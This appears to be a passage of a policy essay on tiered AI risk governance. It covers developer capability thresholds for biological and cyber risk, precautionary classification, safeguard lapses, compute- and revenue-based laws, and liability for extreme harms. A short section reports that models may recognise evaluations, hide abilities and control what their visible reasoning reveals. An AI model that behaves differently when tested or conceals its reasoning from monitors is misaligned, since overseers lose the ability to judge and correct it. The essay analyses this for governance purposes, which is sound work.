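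| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention | GPT-5.5: High |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Gemini 3 Pro: below the level, but past an earlier "alert" threshold |

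The lower thresholds all concern people who could not make such a weapon without help. Anthropic and OpenAI look at what a model enables these people to do. Google DeepMind also considers how much harm would result, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for a model and classify it differently.

Anthropic's higher threshold compares a team using the new model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were last month's model instead, each new release might add only a little help, and the combined help from several releases could exceed the threshold without any single model crossing it.

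The differences are larger for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two thresholds, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic has none. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 of its framework, but it still tests for the ability and restricts it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

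### From test to safeguards: Claude Mythos 5.1

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic published one on 1 September 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Anthropic first judged that the model met the lower biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that earlier in the year, under version 3.2 of its policy, the company had found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed that threshold.

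The higher threshold was harder to assess for this model. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. To develop a new weapon, such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist at every stage, from designing the agent to spreading it.

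Anthropic ran automated tests and evaluations with human participants, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model could not replace the specialist. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the public evidence in its *Review of the CB risk determination* and noted how much the decision depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it could find for this threshold was an RNA design task from May 2026. Human evaluations are probably closer to the real threat, but they are slow, and Anthropic released another model about ten weeks after this one.

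Because the model had met only the lower threshold, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5. Under an arrangement Anthropic introduced in June, anyone can use Fable, which blocks dangerous biology and cybersecurity work, while a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos, which lacks the relevant blocks. The same model thus falls into two tiers depending on who is using it, much as a pathogen may be available only to vetted staff.

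The safeguards also limit legitimate research. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that the company was sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

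A finer division of biological knowledge might lessen that drawback. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 questions written by 15 specialists into three groups. It recommends that models withhold answers to the 249 most dangerous questions from general users, answer 149 others only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144 for everyone. But companies restrict different questions, so a user could assemble dangerous instructions by combining answers from different models. GAO's undercover buyers of radioactive material exploited the same kind of gap between suppliers.

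Restricted access must also be very tight to offset a large increase in ability. Anterola and colleagues model the expected annual harm from one kind of cyberattack as:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One method adds up the harm that AI contributes across different kinds of attack, then scales the total by the model's exposure relative to a publicly available model. For a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion by itself, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of the public level, a 67-fold reduction, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Many of the inputs are illustrative, so the figure is only a rough indication. For biology, there was too little evidence to set any number using the same method.

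### When a company cannot rule an ability out

Test results often fall between a clear pass and a clear fail. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes virology questions, attempts to evade DNA screening, and trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high in the planning trial as those with only the internet. This did not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could not rule it out. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before.

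This is precautionary classification, in which a developer applies the stricter tier because it can't rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI isolated its testing, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, protected its weights better and monitored it wherever it worked as an agent.

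Google DeepMind takes a similar approach by setting an alert threshold below the critical level. Marshall and colleagues report that the company applied precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it placed both models below the critical level for biology.

Precautionary classification suits fat-tailed harm because placing a hazard in too low a tier can do far more damage than placing it in too high a tier. In the earlier example of misplaced hazards, even a small chance that a hazard belonged in the top tier justified putting it there. A rule that required proof of danger would leave many such hazards in the low tier.

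Tests are also much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, just as a clean accident record is weak evidence that a laboratory is safe. A model that succeeds at an attack 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 10 runs of a test. An attacker who could make 100 attempts with that model without being caught would almost certainly succeed at least once.

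Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards once a model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They want the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single noisy result does not trigger the safeguards. But with their statistical method, one success always puts the lower end above zero. This is a minor problem, since one genuine success is good evidence of ability. Setting the number of runs too low would be more dangerous.

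Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a probability below which it considers an ability ruled out, so how strict the precautionary rule is depends on the people applying it. The rule also requires the stricter tier to have adequate safeguards. The 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements. It had not concluded that Astra was Critical, so the partial pause may have been consistent with the framework, but it was milder than full precautionary treatment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version for generally not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

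### Where the biosafety analogy fails

AI companies replace their models within months, and abilities can appear between one model and the next, whereas a laboratory can usually rely on last year's information about plague. On the simulated network attack, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16, but neither ever finished. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs at first and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

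The best evidence about a model's danger may arrive after the company has replaced it. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant improvement overall, although it found signs of help on some tasks. So many people failed in both groups that it could easily have missed an effect. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The trial is good evidence that earlier models gave novices less practical help than the models' knowledge of biology suggested, but it cannot show whether the same is true of Fable 5.

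A model's measured ability also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. When testers let models work with ten times as much text on the network attack, performance improved by up to 59 percent and showed no sign of levelling off. A test with a fixed computing budget can therefore understate what an attacker with more money could do with the same model.

AI Safety Levels also differ from biosafety levels in having no upper limit. Biosafety stops at level 4, and engineers know how to build a BSL-4 laboratory, even if people sometimes misuse or neglect it. Numbering the AI levels suggests that stronger safeguards will exist for each more dangerous model, but nobody has shown that they will.

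Anthropic recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research be able to argue that even leading states could not steal the weights or otherwise use the model to cause a catastrophe. It says the safeguards should also restrain employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic is funding what it calls "moonshot" research into security of this kind, which suggests that adequate protection is not yet available.

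The companies can reply that safeguards improve too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company reported reaching the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The safeguards also seem to catch some real misuse. In September, CBS News's *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development.

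Both are encouraging, but neither shows how many dangerous users got through. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also addresses part of the objection, because the company no longer promises to have a list of controls ready for each future level. The new version describes the uncertainty more honestly but commits the company to less.

### Companies that grade themselves

Laws in several places now require AI companies to have a safety framework, but the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their own models have passed. They also face strong commercial pressure to release models quickly. By contrast, a laboratory that wants to work with Ebola virus in the United States answers to federal inspectors.

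Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had turned off some of its own safeguards by mistake. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off the company's biological classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models without the classifiers. Outside vendors had screened these people, but many of them too weakly to stop even the least sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody noticed the error from the usual records.

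Anthropic later used another model to search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62 others. The lapse may have done no harm. But the safeguards had failed unnoticed, like the drains at Pirbright, so Anthropic did not know about the gap when it assessed its biological risk in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, notes that the company has since revised that assessment for the worse.

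To Anthropic's credit, it found the error and disclosed it in a type of report that its policy has required only since February. A less candid developer might have kept the error quiet, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding out.

Companies can also revise the standards they grade themselves against. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic removed that standard's requirement to protect against some kinds of insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level was many users getting around the restrictions, not a few employees stealing the model. On 26 May 2026, it revised the higher biological threshold, two weeks before publishing the system card for Mythos 5. Each change may have been an improvement, and the timing does not prove a bad motive, but a company that changes a standard shortly before applying it to its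 own model invites questions even if its reasons are good.

Anthropic has admitted smaller lapses in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), which includes a 2024 review of the policy's first year. One set of tests finished three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. That is plausible, but a regulated firm could not normally double its own testing interval after missing a deadline.

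The companies respond mainly with outside review. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages it had removed from the public version of its February report, and answered more than two dozen of their questions. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request a review.

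Such reviews are valuable but mostly optional. Anthropic must commission one only if the trust asks, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. The reviewers can criticise a decision but not reverse it. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

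### Whether the tests can still be trusted

The easiest tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, because the best models now pass nearly all of them. Anterola and colleagues exclude one well-known set of hacking problems because models already solve about 93 percent of it. According to the August blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automating AI research have the same problem. In February Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached that threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

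Even unsaturated tests can give very different results depending on how a company runs them. On one set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, the best published success rate is about 20 percent. OpenAI reported 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, but it used only a subset of the tasks and its own testing software. A threshold defined as a percentage score would mean little unless companies also agreed on the tasks and how to run them.

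A more basic worry is that a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Microbiologists may misjudge a pathogen, but a pathogen cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

Developers have relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this is becoming less reliable. Newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked to, can better control what their written reasoning reveals. The institute also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.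 These findings make it harder to rule out that models are hiding dangerous abilities in ordinary tests, though they do not show that any model is doing so.

Weaker tests should push more models into the stricter tier, because a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability if it cannot trust a reassuring result. Precautionary classification therefore gives some protection against models that underperform on tests, provided the developer recognises that its tests have become unreliable and is willing to accept the stricter tier's requirements.

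## Laws that scale AI developers' duties

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, so some governments have begun to put developers' duties into law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws covering advanced AI models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. These laws rely heavily on proxies, which are easily measured quantities that roughly track the hazard. The two main proxies are the developer's revenue and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

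The state laws are milder than SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the veto, state legislators put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under laws of this kind, a company still chooses its own capability thresholds, but the state can fine it for ignoring them.

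### What the laws require

| Law | Lower tier | Upper tier | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations: also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
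| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations: a public report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year: publish and follow a safety framework, report on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation, upper tier only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations: a public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | Those with revenue above $500 million: also a safety framework and a statement of ownership filed with a new state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

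Suppose a laboratory trains a chatbot with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The laboratory had $200 million in revenue last year and sells the model in Europe and the United States.

Under the EU rules, the model passes 10²⁵ operations early in its first training run. The laboratory has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and the upper-tier duties apply unless the laboratory persuades officials that the model is an exception. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the laboratory's turnover, whichever is higher. Here it is €15 million, because 3 percent of turnover is $6 million.

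The first run alone would fall below California's threshold, but SB 53 also counts later training, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The laboratory must publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but its revenue is too low for it to need a safety framework. New York will treat the laboratory in much the same way from January.

If the laboratory's revenue then rises to $700 million, it enters the upper tier in both states the following year, although the model is as dangerous as before. A rival with a more capable model and revenue of $400 million stays in the lower tier.

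The state laws also grade developers much more finely than they grade harms. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition does not distinguish 50 deaths from 8 billion, a difference of about eight powers of ten. The single-incident test also leaves out technologies that repeatedly cause moderate harm.

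### The federal proposals

In June 2026 a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act proposed federal duties for frontier developers. It would have overridden many state laws, including three that apply to frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so much state law.

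On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of that draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has three tiers:

| Tier | Entry test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each model released; incident reports within 72 hours |
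| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A public safety framework, a yearly outside audit of compliance with it, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

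The audit in the middle tier checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier in the top tier also judges whether the framework is good enough, and covers models that the company uses only internally. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation.

Under the verifier's standard, protection is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This cost-benefit test is reasonable for ordinary harms, but for fat-tailed harms a verifier would have to guess at the worst outcomes, and a company can always point to large benefits.

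The bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Such preemption already faced opposition. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, had called it a "non-starter" during the debate over the June draft.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan's office published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two rival bills. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has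 not formally joined it.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a licensing law, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Governments control dangerous pathogens in a similar way, except that a laboratory applies to work with a known microbe, while an AI developer would apply to release something new each time.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some harms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors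 call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

The SAFE draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use these powers to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research.

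None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The White House has relied instead on a voluntary accord it reached with developers in September. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, one day before New York's law takes effect. This happened without a vote in Congress, but a company that missed the deadline would break its commitment under the accord without breaking the law.

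### What compute misses

Compute has advantages as a test. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. An outsider can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. More compute has also usually produced a more capable model.

But developers can make a finished model more capable without training it further. They can give it better tools, or let it work for longer on each problem, as testers did with the simulated network attack. These changes add nothing to training compute, so they cannot move a model into a higher tier.

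Compute thresholds also miss models that reach the same capability with less compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's skill for a fraction of the compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from frontier models. The July FRONTIER text would extend an emergency order to models derived from a banned one, but its 10²⁶ threshold does not count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total.

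Another is plain progress in training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a capability that takes C operations today will take this many after t months:

C × 2^(−t/8)

After 30 months the requirement falls about 13-fold. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today, ten times the American threshold, would then take about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the reduction could be from about 4-fold to 64-fold.

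A fixed threshold can therefore become too lax. It can also become too strict, because cheaper chips will let many ordinary firms use more than 10²⁶ operations to train models that are by then unremarkable. A regulator might need to move the threshold in either direction, but the July text would let officials only raise it. Officials would have to consider improvements in training methods, but those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

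Current compute thresholds differ tenfold, which suggests that nobody knows at what level the danger begins. Europe's is 10²⁵ operations and the American states' is 10²⁶. A federal draft bill linked to Anthropic combines the 10²⁵ threshold with a $500 million revenue test (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

### What revenue misses

Revenue has a much weaker connection to danger. It is a rough guide to how many people use a model and a good guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a very poor guide to what the model can do.

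Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months, with no product to sell. If a similar laboratory spent $20 billion over three years, trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and used it only for its own research, it would be in California's lower tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. It would also not have to publish a report on the model, because that duty applies only on release. It would still have to report serious incidents.

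The July FRONTIER text has the same gap. Its upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so this laboratory would be in the lowest tier despite spending twice what the top tier requires. The emergency powers would still apply to it, because they cover internal use by any frontier developer. But officials would have little information to act on, since only large developers file the quarterly reports on internal use.

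The sponsors had already narrowed this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft applied a revenue test to every tier, so a laboratory with less than $50 million in revenue would not have counted as a frontier developer. Replacing "and" with "or" in the upper tiers would close most of the remaining gap, since a company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford an audit even if it has no customers.

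### The case for a rough first filter

Defenders of proxies can reply that proxies only determine which developers a regulator should look at. A start-up with a few dozen staff should not have to prove that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, defended its tiers in this way, saying that the bill focused on only a "handful" of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

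There is a good case for using compute to decide which models to test, because testing every model for dangerous capabilities would be slow and expensive, and most models are nowhere near dangerous. A filter can be crude if it includes nearly all the hazardous models and a better test follows. The threshold should be low, since missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one.

The EU comes closest to using compute this way. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations belongs in the upper tier, but the developer can argue for an exception, and the Commission can also move a model below that figure into the tier. The American state laws have no equivalent, so they do not cover a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations at all.

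The defence is weaker for a revenue threshold, because no better test follows it. A developer below the threshold is exempt from the framework and the audit, which might reveal a dangerous model. If the aim is to spare small companies, spending is a better measure of size.

### Eighteen months and ten weeks

Even a well-chosen threshold has to keep up with the technology, and this may be the main weakness of graduated regimes. Anthropic released a new top model in February, April, June, September and November 2026, or about one every ten weeks. The table compares some legal delays with that pace.

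| Step | Time | Ten-week release intervals |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from signature to effect | 3 months | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from passage by the legislature to effect | 18 months | 8 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from the AI Act's entry into force to the first power to fine | 24 months | 10 |
| SAFE draft, from enactment to most measures | 18 months | 8 |
| July FRONTIER text, longest wait for a new threshold (two-year review, then 180 days' notice) | 30 months | 13 |

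Passing a law also takes time. Congress began quickly in 2026, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the FRONTIER Act was introduced only seven weeks after the June draft. The bill then went to committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. By mid-September, 11 other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer or were awaiting the next step, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

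More than a year after SB 53 passed, California was still deciding how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that these decisions will matter well beyond the state.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE draft's 18-month delay its biggest problem. The main protection in the July FRONTIER text's top tier could also have taken about 18 months if officials had used all the time they were allowed. They would have had 180 days to write rules for verifiers and would then have had to license the first one. Developers would have had up to a year after that to hire one.

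Some of this delay is hard to avoid. An agency needs to hire people who understand the models, and companies need to know the rules before anyone can fairly punish them. A rushed standard could also lock in bad tests. But models improved so much during 2026 that a standard designed for those available at the start of the year might have been out of date by the end.

Release counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many duties, such as reporting incidents, make as much sense for the eighth model as for the first. A law that requires a company to keep its framework up to date also doesn't need amending for each new model. Delay matters most for specific thresholds and tests.

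Regulators also need enough staff to use their powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to assess models before release will work only as well as CAISI can keep pace. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released a major model every ten weeks, CAISI would have to assess 26 a year, or one every two weeks.

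### Faster rules and their price

Legislators can let officials change a law's details without passing a new law. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the deadline. In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change the definitions, though the Department of Technology reviews them every year and recommends changes.

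The European method is faster, but it gives unelected officials more power over who has to obey the law. Companies also have a strong incentive to lobby those officials, whose decisions get less publicity than a legislative vote. The July FRONTIER text limited officials' power by letting them only raise the thresholds. This protects companies from an overeager regulator, but it doesn't protect the public from one that industry has captured. I think officials should be able to move thresholds both ways, with published reasons and a legislative veto, even though this gives them more discretion.

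A law can also specify in advance that certain events, such as a test result or an incident, automatically trigger stricter duties. Under the July text, a verifier would have to report some findings without waiting for the next scheduled review. It would have seven days after learning of a new capability that undermined its earlier assessment to report it, and 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk to alert the Commerce Secretary.

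Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law can, so a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work better than fixed rules. Verifiers could certainly update their tests faster than Congress could update a law. The drawback is that a private organisation, hired by the company it assesses, would make judgments that a public official would otherwise have to defend. Officials could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but perhaps only after it had approved a dangerous model.

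Emergency powers are the fastest tool. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model by a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

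An order could thus stop a model within a single release interval, but it would also let one political appointee halt a company's main product on a preliminary judgment. Except for constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The bill would impose some checks. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and send it to Congress within three days. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), no other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. The draft linked to Anthropic would instead have courts order the halt, also for 45 days, so a judge would be involved from the start.

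Emergency powers also work only if officials notice the danger. Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, officials could halt a model but would have few of the routine tests that might help them decide when to do so. They might also hesitate over a model with a small chance of causing an enormous catastrophe, because such a risk seldom looks imminent.

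The SAFE draft's limits on capability growth would address the problem by slowing the technology instead of speeding up the rules. If a developer could make only a modest advance between reviews, a standard written for the last model would still roughly fit the next. But CAISI would need to measure capability growth reliably, which is already difficult with existing tests. It would also be deciding how quickly useful medicines and software arrive, as well as the dangers, which is a great deal of power to give an agency that Congress has not yet established in law.

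## Liability that rises with severity

Laboratory rules, licences and capability thresholds all depend on somebody grading a hazard before it does harm, but liability doesn't. A company that injures people has to pay them afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. Greater damage means greater payments, so liability rises with severity even without predefined tiers.

### Why paying for harm makes companies careful

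Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $500 million of damage. For $2 million a year, the owner could run a backup cooling system that halves the chance. If the owner has to pay for all the damage, the system is worth buying because it cuts expected payments by $2.5 million a year. A system with the same effect that cost $3 million a year would not be worth buying, either for the owner or for society, because it would cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

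The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general version. A firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Society wants the lowest possible total of:

x + p(x) × h

A firm that pays h after every accident wants to minimize the same sum. The firm needs to know the figures, but a regulator does not.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In most other cases they apply the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care.

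The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had handled the mooring lines. She struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

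B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held that the barge owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. At the chemical plant, the system costs $2 million (B) and reduces the risk by half a percentage point, so P × L is 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million. Because this is more than B, an owner who did without the system would be negligent.

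In Shavell's basic model, strict liability and negligence both lead a firm to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it also has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took. This is hard when the technology is new and the firm understands it far better than the court does.

Negligence also leaves firms too little reason to give up an activity that stays dangerous even when they are careful. A laboratory that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing after an escape, so it would have no financial reason to ask whether the experiment was worth the remaining risk. Shavell notes the same problem with anything courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research into safer methods. Strict liability addresses both problems because firms owe damages however careful they were,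 which makes it the better rule for a hazard that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares the two approaches on four points:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm
- whether victims would sue
- what each system costs to run

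Companies usually know more about their own technology than regulators do, which favours liability. Liability can also be cheaper to run than regulation, since courts act only after someone is hurt. But the cases that do arise are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Liability has a serious weakness for some hazards because the injurer may never be successfully sued. An oil spill has an obvious source, but people still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. If injurers pay in only a fraction q of cases, courts can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by 1/q. A polluter who gets caught a quarter of the time should pay four times the harm each time it is caught. This works only if the polluter can afford the higher damages.

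Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that it is usually best to use liability and regulation together. The regulator in the model cannot tell which firms are most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. On its own, that standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. But if firms can pay for only a small enough part of the harm, or rarely face a lawsuit, liability adds nothing and firms do only what the standard requires.

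### A $10 billion firm and a $10 trillion risk

Extreme harms come close to that last case. Imagine a firm worth $10 billion that runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. The firm cannot pay more than it has, so:

expected harm = $10 trillion / 10,000 = $1 billion a year

expected payment = $10 billion / 10,000 = $1 million a year

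The firm bears 0.1 percent of the expected harm, and nothing deters it from imposing the other 99.9 percent. A safety programme that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would be worthwhile for society because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the firm only $500,000.

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that such a firm will take too little care and engage in activities it ought to avoid. His example is a utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

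The negligence rule does slightly better here, because a firm that takes the required care avoids all liability. For the safety programme, that would double the firm's saving from $500,000 to $1 million, which is still only a hundredth of the programme's cost.

Even a company worth $1 trillion would face at most 10 percent of the expected harm. That figure assumes the company could turn its market value into cash after the disaster, when investors would be selling its shares and perhaps those of other companies.

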